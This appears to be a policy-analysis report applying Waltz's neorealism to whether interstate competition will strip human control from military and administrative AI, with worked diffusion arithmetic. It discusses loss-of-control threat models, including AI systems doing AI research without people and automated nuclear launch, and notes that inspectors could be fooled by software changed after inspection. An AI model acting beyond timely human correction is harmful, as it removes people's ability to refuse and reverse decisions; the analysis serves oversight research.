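# Selection and Imitation among States and the Automation of War and Government

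## How competition is said to make states alike

Neorealism, or structural realism, is a theory of international politics that explains what happens among states mainly by the setting in which they act, where many states of unequal strength have no government above them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz argued that competing states come to resemble one another, because each has reason to copy whatever makes its rivals strong, and those that fail to copy tend to fall behind.

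Waltz had armies, weapons and diplomacy in mind. His argument now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because armed forces and government offices are handing tasks to it. A state whose machines act without waiting for people may fight faster or govern more cheaply than one whose machines wait. If so, and if Waltz is right about competition, people could lose control of military and administrative decisions in one state after another without any government wanting this. Whether competitive pressure is strong and quick enough to cause this depends on how states copy one another, and Waltz limited his claim more than a brief summary of it suggests.

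### Waltz's argument

As Mearsheimer (2009) explains in *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumes that states are the main actors, that they live in anarchy, meaning only that there is no higher authority, and that their first aim is to survive. From these assumptions he derives what he calls self-help. A state under attack has no police to call, and its allies may not come, so each state tries to be able to look after itself.

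For Waltz, the international system is something like a market. People with things to sell create a market as a by-product, and it then limits what any of them can charge. Ruggie's (1983) review of Waltz's book, *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, summarizes how the international system forms in the same way. States pursue their own ends, and together they produce a system that can keep them from getting what they intend.

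Self-help also explains why states take on much the same tasks, though they differ greatly in how well they can perform them. Inside a country, a town can live by making shoes because a government polices the trade that brings in its food. A state that specialized that much would depend on suppliers who could cut it off. This similarity of tasks has little bearing on AI, since every state of any size has a defence ministry, whether people or machines choose the targets.

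States can protect themselves by internal efforts, such as building up their economy or army or thinking of a cleverer strategy, and by external ones, such as strengthening an alliance or weakening a hostile one. Once some states do any of this successfully, Waltz writes, others will "emulate them or fall by the wayside". In his account, this makes states' methods alike and leads states to balance one another's power.

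Copying is only one way for a state to respond to a threat. A state that fears a rival's new weapon can build the same weapon, build something different that defeats it, or find an ally that already has it. All of these are balancing in Waltz's sense. Even if a threatened state must respond, it takes a further argument about a particular practice to show that the state must adopt it.

### Competition and socialization

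Waltz names two processes, competition and socialization, through which the system acts on its members and reduces variety among them. In competition, each unit decides for itself and prospers or fails as a result. When a firm finds a cheaper way to make its product, its rivals must match its price or lose customers. In socialization, members of a group praise, mock and shun one another until their conduct falls within a common range.

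He gives examples of both competition and socialization among states. After Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870, the major continental powers copied its general staff, which he counts as an effect of competition in arms. His example of socialization is the Bolsheviks, who came to power scorning diplomatic convention and promising world revolution. By 1922 they needed agreements with other governments, and the foreign minister they sent to the Genoa conference dressed and behaved like any other diplomat. They conformed because they needed partners, not because rivals who followed diplomatic convention had defeated them.

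The line between competition and socialization is blurry. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, uses competition to mean the elimination of unfit states and socialization to mean imitation of successful ones. Yet Waltz places the copying of the Prussian staff under competition, though it is surely imitation. Predicting how fast a practice will spread requires separating elimination, copying a winner and fitting in with neighbours, because they happen at different speeds.

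Rendall also traces the reasoning to economics. In the second quarter of the twentieth century, economists were finding that managers did not make the calculations that textbooks attributed to them, and perhaps could not. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that economists could set those calculations aside and study the market as a whole, which would favour firms with profitable habits, however they had acquired them. Stephen Enke compared the surviving entrepreneurs to flies that happen to be inside a warm house on a cold night and survive without having better judgement than the flies outside.

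Waltz cites neither man, but he adopted their indifference to motive. "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality", he wrote, and Mearsheimer quotes the line against scholars who think otherwise. Applied to AI, the theory implies that machine decision-making could spread among states even if no cabinet ever concluded that machines ought to decide. It would be enough for some states to drift into it, for good reasons or bad, and for the rest to fare worse.

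### What Waltz left open

Waltz expects states to imitate one another, but he does not claim to know which practices they will copy, or "how quickly and closely". This gap matters a great deal for human control, because a practice that spreads in five years may not leave time for accidents, treaties and second thoughts, as one that takes sixty years would.

Mearsheimer identifies a related limit in Waltz's theory. Waltz thinks that states often act foolishly, so he tries to explain outcomes, such as the tendency of alliances to form against a state that becomes too powerful. He leaves the behaviour of particular states to a separate theory of foreign policy, which would deal largely with domestic politics. Mearsheimer thinks that Waltz therefore cannot explain outcomes either, since they result largely from how the great powers behave. Even if Mearsheimer is wrong about that, Waltz's theory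 is not meant to predict whether a particular government will let a machine fire without approval. Waltz would only expect a state that chooses badly to suffer for it eventually.

Some of Waltz's successors tried to specify when states respond to competitive pressure. According to Mearsheimer, Barry Posen held that states follow strategic logic when others seriously threaten them, but that in quieter times the pathologies of military organizations prevail. If Posen is right, what armies do with AI in peacetime is weak evidence of what they need to compete. They might automate too little, because officers hold on to decisions that machines make better, or too much, because they buy machines that don't help them win.

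Waltz also makes an exception for states outside the immediate arena of competition. The continental powers copied the Prussian staff but Britain and the United States did not, which he attributes to their position outside the competition. The exception is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test fairly, because a researcher can always decide afterwards that a state which failed to copy must have been outside the competition. A fair test requires identifying the competing states before looking at which ones copied.

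The most consequential limit is that states rarely die. Waltz calls their death rate "remarkably low" and counts four involuntary deaths in the half-century before he wrote. At that rate, elimination spreads a useful practice very slowly. Suppose that 50 of 100 states have the practice. Even if all four states that die over fifty years lack it, its share rises only to 50 of 96, or about 52 per cent. At that pace, with no new states appearing, it would take more than five centuries to reach 90 per cent.

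The calculation is generous because real conquest is less selective than that. Deaths of states have come in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars, with long gaps between them. Rendall quotes John Setear, who asked whether Switzerland and Sweden really conducted their foreign policies so much better in the Second World War than Belgium and Norway, which Germany overran. Geography seems the more likely explanation. Rendall adds that even if scholars have undercounted the deaths, the rate is far below anything in biology, and that new states have appeared much faster than old ones have vanished. Edith Penrose had made a similar complaint about the economists in 1952, writing that nothing in the way firms come into being guarantees that there will always be more of them than can survive.

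Waltz replied that great powers are like firms in an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, where firms seldom go bankrupt but their fortunes still rise and fall. Rendall thinks this is a good reply, and it probably is, but it changes what "fall by the wayside" means, because the penalty is now loss of rank. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while stronger states collapsed. A government may decide to accept loss of rank for the sake of other things it cares about, but few would accept conquest for the same reason.

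The reply preserves the importance of the leading states. Rendall observes that corner shops outnumber Walmarts, yet the giants define the market. By the same reasoning, the fact that many states keep people in charge of their weapons could be reassuring but nearly irrelevant if the three or four strongest did not.

If few states die, those that become alike must do so mostly by changing their practices. The argument therefore depends more on imitation than on elimination. In Rendall's terms, a state can pass on its traits by having babies, such as colonies that become states, or by having students, states that copy it. Among great powers, students matter far more. But imitation depends on people's judgement in a way that elimination does not. Somebody has to notice a rival's success, work out which of its many practices produced it, and persuade a treasury to fund the same thing. Each step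 takes time, can go wrong, and gives somebody a chance to object.

The spread of a practice does not prove that it was good for the state that began it. Modern nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germans then copied it, and a united, nationalistic Germany eclipsed France. Rendall says that nationalism both raised and lowered French influence.

### Four routes by which a practice spreads

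Waltz's two processes thus include at least three different mechanisms, and we need a fourth to account for AI. Wendt (1999), in *Social Theory of International Politics*, separates natural selection from cultural selection, but a finer division is more useful here.

*Selection by elimination* occurs when a practice spreads because rivals conquer or absorb the states that lack it, or because those states collapse. Suppose six of the ten cafés on a street refuse cards, and all six go out of business. Every remaining café takes cards, though no owner has changed her mind.

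*Imitation*, which political scientists also call emulation, happens when a state copies a practice because it seems to have made another state successful. The state may be wrong about what caused the success. For example, a café owner who sees a queue next door might credit the sourdough and start baking it, when the customers are queuing for the coffee.

In *socialization*, a state conforms to practices common among states because standing apart puts it at a disadvantage, whether or not the practices help it win. Similarly, a young lawyer may buy a dark suit because she expects judges and clients to take her less seriously without it, even though she doesn't expect to argue better in it.

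*Anticipation* occurs when a state adopts a practice before any contest has tested it, because the state expects to lose without it. Similarly, a bookseller who has never lost a sale to the internet might open an online shop because he is sure he soon will.

These routes differ most in what corrects a mistake. Elimination reliably removes useless practices, at least over a long enough run. Imitation is less reliable because the imitator may misidentify what caused a success, but it at least starts from a real one. Anticipation cannot be checked until the contest comes. No two great powers have fought a war with advanced AI on both sides, so there is no victor to copy. A state that removes people from its decisions to win such a war is therefore acting on anticipation, even if its generals cite lessons learned elsewhere.

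Socialization can push armies to keep or to drop the rule that an officer must approve each strike, depending on what most other armies do. An army that drops the rule while most keep it may find allies reluctant to operate beside it, and one that keeps it after most have dropped it looks old-fashioned.

All four routes also depend on domestic politics. Rendall accuses neorealists of assuming that whatever helps a group will spread even when it harms the members who carry it, a mistake biologists know well. A minister may lose her seat for introducing a practice that strengthens the state. Whatever the enemy does, a general has reason to be cautious about automation if it would shrink his command, and a president has reason to hurry it if he finds soldiers less obedient than software.

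### Automating a task and removing human control

States that copy one another's use of AI could be copying two different changes, which need not go together. The first is delegation, which means giving a machine a task or decision that a person used to handle. The second is the removal of human control. As used here, human control means that people can understand a decision, refuse it and reverse it in time to change its outcome, so formal approval alone is not enough.

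A government could keep control while automating nearly every task it performs, or lose control of its most important decision by automating a single task, such as launching a retaliatory strike. There are four steps between a machine that helps and a machine that nobody can correct. The examples, one from an air-defence battery and one from an office that pays welfare benefits, are invented.

| Step | Air-defence battery | Benefits office |
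|---|---|---|
| Machine advises | Software marks an aircraft as probably hostile; an officer decides what to do | Software flags a claim as doubtful; a clerk looks into it and decides |
| Machine acts after approval | Software picks the target and aims; nothing fires until the officer consents | Software drafts a refusal; nothing goes out until the clerk signs |
| Machine acts unless stopped | The battery fires at the end of a countdown that the officer can halt | Payments end on a set date unless a clerk steps in |
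| Machine acts beyond timely correction | The battery fires before the officer can grasp what is happening | Payments end, and the family loses its home before anyone reviews the case |

The last step differs from the others because correction comes after the harm, whether the system acts quickly or slowly. The battery acts in seconds. The benefits office acts over months, but an appeal that takes a year still comes too late to prevent an eviction that takes eight weeks.

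The steps describe what people can actually do, so an organization's own account of its procedures may overstate how much control people have. An officer who must approve two hundred targets in an hour has eighteen seconds for each. Under the written procedure, the machine acts after approval. But if eighteen seconds is too short to find out what the target is, the approval is a formality and the machine is acting beyond timely correction.

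### When competition would force the last step

Competition could put strong pressure on states to automate but only weak pressure on them to give up control. It would force them to give up control only if four conditions held at the same time.

Competition would push states to remove human control only if doing so brought a large advantage. The proper comparison is between a machine that people can still correct and the same machine when they cannot. An army or a ministry can get most of what it wants from AI, such as searching images, planning supply or drafting letters, while a person is still able to refuse. Any extra gain from removing that person has to come from saving seconds, from weapons that keep working after the enemy jams their radio link, or from saving the reviewers' salaries. Errors that nobody could stop would count against that gain.

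For imitation to work, rivals would have to be able to see the advantage of giving up human control. A foreign attaché can count drones, but whether anyone could have called one back depends on software and standing orders, which armies keep secret. The effect of automation on a victory is also hard to isolate, because the victor will have had better sensors, more ammunition or a worse opponent as well. Governments that can't see the advantage might instead give up control because they fear that a rival has done so, even if the rival has not and there is nothing to gain. Competition would still be the cause, but it would work through beliefs that had not been tested in battle.

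Competition would spread the removal of human control only if rivals could copy it. Removing control can be as simple as deleting an approval step, but a state benefits only if its machines are good enough to act alone. That takes data, engineers, equipment and an army willing to reorganize around the machines. Political scientists call the money and organizational flexibility needed to take up a military innovation "adoption capacity". A state without enough of it could take on the risk of removing control without gaining the benefit.

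Finally, the states that refrain would have to suffer before they could adjust. Adjusting includes all of Waltz's internal and external efforts: finding an ally, building a countermeasure, or waiting to see how the new practice turns out and adopting it late. A government that can watch for two years and then catch up loses little by holding back. One that could not recover from a first defeat has to guess beforehand whether to adopt the practice. Armies and government offices probably differ more on this point than on any other. A ministry that keeps clerks in charge of benefit claims may pay more per claim each year than a neighboring state's ministry, but it can change course in any year. An army that kept its officers in charge might not learn that this was a mistake until the first night of a war, when it could be too late to change.

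## Theoretical arguments that competition will remove human control

Most writers who expect competition to take decisions away from people argue that each state will have good reasons to hand over a little more decision-making, until nobody can correct the machines. Most of these arguments rest on an older idea about how war and trade shape technology.

### Competition as a filter

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the name military-economic adaptationism to the idea that intense military or economic competition pushes societies towards whatever technology and forms of organization win, whether or not the people in them like the result. He thought competition could explain why technological determinism might be true. This is the view that technology largely follows its own course and reshapes society. Scholars mostly use the phrase to dismiss one another's work, but Dafoe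 thought the view deserved more respect.

Competition can remove human control only if three conditions hold. Societies must differ in the technology they use or in how they organize themselves around it. Those differences must affect which societies win wars or grow rich. And the winning arrangements must spread, because winners absorb losers or losers copy them. Suppose some armies require an officer's consent for each strike and others don't. If the armies without the rule win more often, and the rest copy them or disappear, the rule will vanish. If both kinds of army win equally often, the rule's survival will depend on habit, law or fashion rather than competition.

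If the theory is right, people's intentions matter less in the long run than they seem to at the time. An arrangement can spread because it produces power, even if it makes almost everyone's life worse. A society that refuses a winning technology will suffer for it unless something, such as an ocean or a strong ally, shelters it from competition. The theory also implies that people have more freedom to choose their technology when competition is mild.

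Dafoe did not think this made choice an illusion. In his view, determinists and their critics can both be right because they look at different scales. A researcher who studied one ministry for two years would find officials arguing over whether a clerk should sign each refusal of benefits, and might conclude that personalities and budgets decided the outcome. A comparison of fifty ministries over a century might show that none of them still had such clerks.

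An army can also change without first losing a war. Officers study their rivals, run exercises and imagine defeats, and they discard whatever they think would lose. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", and it corresponds to what the previous section called anticipation. It makes competition work much faster, because officers can imagine defeats every year.

Small differences matter unusually much in war because the outcome depends on relative performance. A farmer whose tractor is slightly worse than her neighbour's still brings in most of her harvest, but an army slightly worse than its enemy may lose everything. If two armies fight 101 separate engagements and whoever wins most of them wins the war, an army with a 55 per cent chance of winning each engagement wins the war about 84 per cent of the time. If waiting for an officer's consent lowered an army's chance of winning each engagement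 by five percentage points, the consent rule could therefore lose it the war. The same reasoning would favour keeping the rule if officers caught enough of the machines' mistakes to raise that chance by five points.

Dafoe qualified the theory by noting that military competition is much less severe today than it was through most of history, so selection is weaker. He also warned that theories of this kind invite "just so stories", explanations made up afterwards to fit whatever happened. An adaptationist could credit officers with winning battles if armies keep them, and machines if armies drop them. Anyone applying the theory to AI can avoid this only by stating beforehand why removing people should help a state win, and in which contests.

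### A state that needs fewer people

States have always needed many people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

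AI could make states less dependent on their citizens. If machines do most of the work, the state can live on taxes from AI profits. If machines staff the police and the army, a government no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Surveillance may also let it stop a protest before a crowd forms. If machines draft and interpret the law, citizens may need a machine to find out what the law is.

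Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states would replace people with AI. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give AI more power, and early adopters may gain most. AI could also run government offices more cheaply and consistently than officials. Finally, machines that a ruler successfully controls do not take bribes, build a following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

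Governments also have reasons to automate that do not involve competition with other states. A government with no foreign enemies would still want cheap administration and obedient police. People could therefore lose influence over the state even if Waltz's theory of competition among states were entirely wrong, and evidence that governments are automating does not by itself show that other governments forced them to.

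The argument also relies on different mechanisms within states and between them. Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This is selection by elimination, but they are describing decision-makers at all levels. Managers can be fired, ministers can lose elections and companies can go bankrupt, so elimination can work quickly inside a state even though states themselves last. When they discuss rivalry between states, they write about relative power and disadvantage. A government worried about those would imitate its rivals or act in anticipation, long before anyone conquered it.

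The concern of Kulveit and colleagues also differs partly from the loss of human control as this report uses the term. If a dictator could understand, refuse and recall every action of his robot army, the army would be under human control, though his subjects would have lost any power over him. Kulveit and colleagues would reasonably count those subjects as disempowered. The two concerns coincide only in their more extreme scenarios, where even the rulers cannot follow what the state is doing.

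Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy*, arguing that people will lose control by becoming dependent on AI. They start from a premise close to Waltz's self-help. In the economy, they expect AI to begin with emails and office chores, move on to running projects and departments, and eventually manage supply chains that no person can follow. Each firm that speeds up this way puts pressure on the others to do the same. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and switching off the AI becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

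The military version of this argument has been called the "cession of authority". An army without AI would lose to one that had it, so governments could not remove the technology once they had adopted it. Humans would gradually lose control without a coup, through a series of small decisions that each save time or money.

This argument has a gap, because an army that cannot fight without AI may still be able to control it. Modern armies also depend on radios without losing control to them. The argument is much stronger if dependence makes it more dangerous to overrule the AI. For example, a commander might suspect that her air-defence software is misidentifying civilian aircraft, but be able to stop it only by leaving a city undefended for the night. She would keep the authority to stop it but would hardly ever use it. The rule requiring human approval could remain formally in force for decades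 while this happened.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat the loss of human control as settled. They list keeping meaningful human control over AI-assisted command among the hard problems a state must manage as it builds up its forces. In their account of the economy, competition eliminates firms that are slow to adopt AI. The pressure they describe on armies comes instead from anticipating defeat, because no army has yet lost a great-power war for lack of AI.

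### When speed beats accuracy

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) gives a more specific reason to remove the officer rather than give him better machines. Scharre thought that, given the limits of AI at the time, people and machines working together would make the best decisions. But machines are faster, and in some fights the faster side wins even if it makes worse decisions. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, raised the possibility that competitors would build fully autonomous weapons while American machines still only helped people. If those weapons decided faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

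Whether fast but less accurate decisions win depends on the kind of fight. Suppose two guns have one shot each. The automated gun fires after five seconds and picks the right target 70 per cent of the time. The supervised gun fires after fifteen seconds, because an officer checks the target, and picks the right one 95 per cent of the time. If they spot each other at the same moment, and a correctly aimed shot always destroys its target, the automated gun wins 70 per cent of the duels. The supervised gun wins about 28 per cent, because it survives to fire only when the automated gun has picked the wrong target. If both guns instead fire at a parked convoy that can't shoot back, the supervised gun is more accurate by 25 percentage points, and the automated gun fires three shots in ten at something else, possibly its own side's trucks.

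Work's worry is therefore sound for duels but weak for much of the rest of war. Armies already let machines react on their own to incoming rockets and missiles, where the fight resembles a duel. Scharre worries that machine control will spread from these narrow cases to whole operations. One state automates to react faster. Its rival feels less safe and automates too, which cancels the first state's advantage and gives it a reason to automate further. After enough rounds, the fighting moves too quickly for anyone to follow. Some Chinese scholars call that point a battlefield "singularity", and some American scholars speak of "hyperwar". Political leaders might then be unable to hold a war to its original aims, or end it, because their own forces were acting faster than they could decide.

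Scharre compares this with financial markets, where firms trade in milliseconds and prices sometimes collapse within minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. States would have to agree on circuit breakers themselves because they have no regulator above them, a condition that Waltz calls anarchy and takes as his starting point.

This argument holds even if no state is eliminated and states hardly imitate one another in the strict sense, because each government is responding to a war it expects. Such anticipation can spread a practice that helps nobody. In Scharre's example from the First World War, Germany took up chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and the result was more suffering on both sides without much military advantage for either. Selection by elimination could not explain the spread of such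 a weapon, because it did not make its users more likely to survive.

Fear of falling behind could also lead armies to field machines before they have tested them. Scharre describes the V-22, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. A future enemy is a convenient excuse for such shortcuts, but in this case the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

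Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same reasoning with higher stakes. In their scenario, a state lets AI systems do AI research without people, hoping to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything). They fear that officials would accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control if the alternative was to lose to a rival. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk is about 33,000 times as large. If three states each took that risk independently, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27 per cent.

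Weak states may be the most tempted to risk removing human control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may feel that it can't wait for an officer to decide, whereas a state confident of winning can. So the most powerful armies need not be the first to remove human control, although Waltz's theory suggests watching them most closely.

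Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, agrees that governments are racing because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, but argues that they can refuse to build the most dangerous systems, as they have refused other technologies. If he is right that fear drives the race, states could in principle slow it by giving one another less to fear. Reducing fear would not stop selection by elimination, however, because that process does not depend on what anyone believes.

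### Wanting the enemy to keep its officers

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* to armed forces. They work at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, but the views are their own. They write that military leaders in an arms race will "inevitably conclude" that faster and perhaps cheaper machines should replace human operators, and that a general who declines to adopt them may look irresponsible. They argue that as machines take over, operations become too complicated for anyone to oversee effectively.

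"Inevitably" is too strong, because it is justified only if the machine does the job better once nobody can overrule it, which is disputed. The remark about looking irresponsible is more plausible, and it suggests a different route to automation. A general may automate because he expects to lose a war otherwise (anticipation), or because other generals and his parliament would think him backward if he didn't (socialization).

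Their most interesting idea is that each nation might do best to insist that its *adversaries* keep people in control of their weapons. They think autonomous systems pursuing military goals without any human compassion would endanger everybody more than the enemy's officers do, even if those officers aren't kind.

A state would also have selfish reasons to want its enemy to keep people in charge, which Fujimoto and Benz call counterintuitive. Waiting for an officer's approval may slow the enemy down, and it may prevent an accidental war. But the enemy can work this out too, and will suspect that a demand to keep people in charge is a trick to slow it down. Whether it could ever agree depends on how it ranks two outcomes.

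If each state would rather keep its officers as long as its rival does, and would remove them only out of fear that the rival is about to, then the two sides mainly need reassurance that the other has kept its officers. Neither has a reason to cheat. But if each state would remove its officers even if it knew that its rival had kept them, because the speed would win it the war, then each would be tempted to break an agreement, even though both might still prefer that neither removed them. They would need inspections good enough to catch a cheat in time.

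Inspections are hard in either case. Fujimoto and Benz recall how inspectors under a Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles distinguished the Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads, which formed different patterns. Nobody has a comparable instrument for checking whether an officer can stop a weapon. A rival could show inspectors a button that an officer must press before a weapon fires, then change the software after they leave so that the weapon can fire without it.

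These authors do not think that competition makes the loss of human control inevitable. A state that fears a rival's machines can try to persuade the rival to do without them. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a more coercive approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, with anything from hacking to strikes on data centres. A state that can sabotage a rival's project does not have to match it. The threat works best against a few large data centres, and would do little about thousands of drones already in service.

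### If states rarely die

Wendt accepts that natural selection once shaped the behaviour of states. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that there were 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, against about 200 at the end of the twentieth century. Wendt thinks that being bad at power politics was probably part of the reason so many failed to survive. But selection works only while survival is hard. Since the modern system of sovereign states took shape in 1648, the death rate of states has fallen sharply, though wars and inequalities of power have continued. Small countries have thrived. Germany and Japan brought ruin on themselves in the Second World War and became great powers again. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, it was driven out by a worldwide coalition, most of whose members had no selfish stake in Kuwait.

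Carneiro's figures make the objection stronger than Wendt does. A fall from 600,000 political units to 200 over three thousand years means that their number halved about every 260 years. This average hides bursts of conquest and the founding of new states. But even in the long era when most political units vanished, their number fell by only about a quarter of one per cent a year. Selection at that rate is too slow to rely on for anyone who expects AI to transform armies within twenty years.

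Wendt attributes the low death rate of states to sovereignty. States recognize one another's right to exist, so they limit their aggression. A state's survival therefore depends only loosely on how well it is run.

A defender of the AI arguments can accept nearly all of this, because none of those arguments requires a state to die. Scharre's governments act because they fear losing, Hendrycks's armies worry about facing a better one, and the officials in *Gradual Disempowerment* lose their jobs while their countries survive. The protection that Wendt describes is also uneven. A country that trusts its allies and its borders can tolerate slow officers, while one whose neighbour denies its right to exist has less room for delay and may be more willing to automate early as a result.

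But Wendt's account of imitation raises a problem for this answer, because what counts as success varies between societies and periods. He observes that people in the United States usually measure it in money, whereas in medieval Europe a virtuous life often counted for more. He also distinguishes material success, meaning power or wealth, from prestige. If governments came to see losing control of weapons as a disgrace, they might copy the armies that had kept control, even if this made their own armies slower. One bad defeat could change their minds, though, since generals tend to respect an army that has just beaten them.

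The argument that competition will remove human control assumes that states which hold back from automating suffer before they can adjust. Wendt gives good reason to doubt this for most states most of the time, but much less reason to doubt it for the few that expect to fight a strong neighbour soon. So the pressure to remove human control probably varies a great deal between countries.

### If cheap prediction makes judgment scarce

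The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that easier prediction makes human judgment more valuable in war. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether the vehicle under a tarpaulin is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth endangering the school next door.

More machine prediction could raise the value of human judgment. An army that used to identify ten vehicles a day and can now identify a thousand has a hundred times as many decisions to make about what to do with them, and more chances to act on a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz retell the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a computer and satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, one after another. Procedure required him to report an attack, but he correctly judged that the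 system was wrong. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds some reasons to keep such people, which count against the advantage of removing human control. Machines might make more rational decisions than leaders do, but AI improves unevenly, and a system that is brilliant at most things may miss something obvious to any adult. Enemies can also trick AI systems. If nobody can step in, an enemy who finds one reliable trick can use it repeatedly until somebody rewrites the software.

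The weakness of the reply is that judgment can be valuable even when nobody has time to exercise it. In the earlier example of an army that identifies a thousand vehicles a day, ten officers working eight hours each would have a little under five minutes per vehicle, where they once had eight hours. Their judgment is worth more than before because it is scarcer. An army short of ammunition can get more, but it cannot train ten thousand good officers in a week. It may well prefer a decision nobody has examined to one that arrives too late.

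Officers could instead exercise their judgment before the battle by deciding which kinds of target the machine may attack, where and for how long, and then let it act within those limits. This might preserve most of what people care about when conditions are stable, as when a ship defends itself in an empty sea. It preserves much less when the situation changes after they set the limits. If officers approve an attack on a building that holds ammunition in the morning, and families later take shelter there, the earlier decision does not protect them.

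This reply casts doubt on whether removing human control brings a large advantage at all. Most likely, it does in fights that resemble the duel between two guns, but usually doesn't in planning, logistics or the choice of whether to go to war, where there are minutes or days to think. Petrov's case falls in between, because he had to decide quickly but had long enough to be sceptical. Theory can't establish how many of war's decisions are of each kind, and the experiments on people working with machines bear on this more directly.

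### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre fears a spiral of automation, but he wrote his article to deny that there is an AI arms race. He agrees with the political scientist Heather Roff that the phrase misrepresents the competition, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. He also argues that spending on AI did not fit Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which involves abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. In the 2020 fiscal year, by one outside estimate, the US Department of Defense spent $5 billion on AI research and development, about 0.7 per cent of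 its budget.

The figure is old, but the more serious problem is that Wallace's test could hardly detect a race in military AI, because it measures the growth of the whole military budget and AI was only a small part of that. If that $5 billion had doubled every year for three years and nothing else had changed, the whole budget would have grown by about 5 per cent over the period, or less than 2 per cent a year, which is an ordinary increase in peacetime.

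Spending is a poor guide to how much control humans keep, since removing an approval step barely changes a government's budget. Spending matters more to whether rivals can copy a machine good enough to act alone. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run it on, which would mean most states would be unable to get the best systems. But a desperate government might still connect a mediocre system to its missiles.

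Scharre objects to the term "arms race", but his fears about automation do not depend on it. He thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better, meaning that what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe. He is even willing to speak of an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, where predators and prey evolve to outrun each other and neither ends up ahead.

The label may still do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) continues to use it, and argues that when one country develops a new military use of AI, others feel they must quickly match it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), however, warns that governments could bring AI into decisions about war in response to threats that the companies selling the systems have exaggerated, and that the race may be more rhetoric than reality.

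This dispute concerns whether rivals can see an advantage in removing human control or only imagine one. Governments mostly have to guess, so calling the competition a race matters more than it would if the advantage were obvious. Ministers who hear every week that they are losing a race will tend to guess that the other side has already removed human control. Scharre therefore advises governments to stop claiming that there is a race. He also wants them to spend visibly on testing and safety research, because a rival has more reason to believe a signal that costs money.

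## Models of how fast a practice spreads among states

If governments remove human control partly because they suspect that their rivals already have, the change could be quick, even though states rarely die. The speed depends mostly on how the practice spreads, and simple arithmetic shows that some routes are much faster than others.

### Elimination and imitation compared

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 10 of 100 states let their weapons fire without an officer's consent. How long will the practice take to spread to 90 states?

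The time a practice takes to spread from 10 percent to 90 percent of states is easiest to calculate using odds, meaning the number of states with the practice divided by the number without it. The odds must grow 81-fold, from one-ninth to nine. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so if the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) rises by the same amount each year, the number of years needed is 4.39 divided by that amount.

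Suppose first that the practice spreads only by elimination, and that the annual death rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for states without it than for states with it. The log-odds then rise by about 0.005 a year, so the required rise of 4.39 takes about 880 years. Even this slow spread assumes a high death rate. About twenty states would die for lack of the practice in the first fifty years, whereas Waltz counted four involuntary deaths from all causes in half a century.

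Elimination would also leave very few states. If all ten original users survived and nobody founded new states, the practice would reach 90 per cent only when just one of the other ninety states remained. New states could replace those eliminated, but if they took up the practice in the same proportion as existing states, reaching 90 per cent would still take 880 years.

Now suppose that no state dies, but states copy one another. Each year, every state without the practice looks at one other state, chosen at random. If that state has the practice, there is a 20 per cent chance that the observer copies it. At the start only one state in ten has the practice, so about 2 per cent of the states without it adopt it in a year. When half of all states have it, 10 per cent of the rest adopt it in a year. The log-odds rise by a constant 0.2 a year, so the rise of 4.39 needed to go from 10 to 90 per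 cent of states takes about 22 years.

| Yearly rise in log-odds | By elimination alone: extra deaths a year per 100 states without the practice | By imitation alone: adoptions a year per 100 such states, when half of all states have it | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 880 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 10 | 22 |
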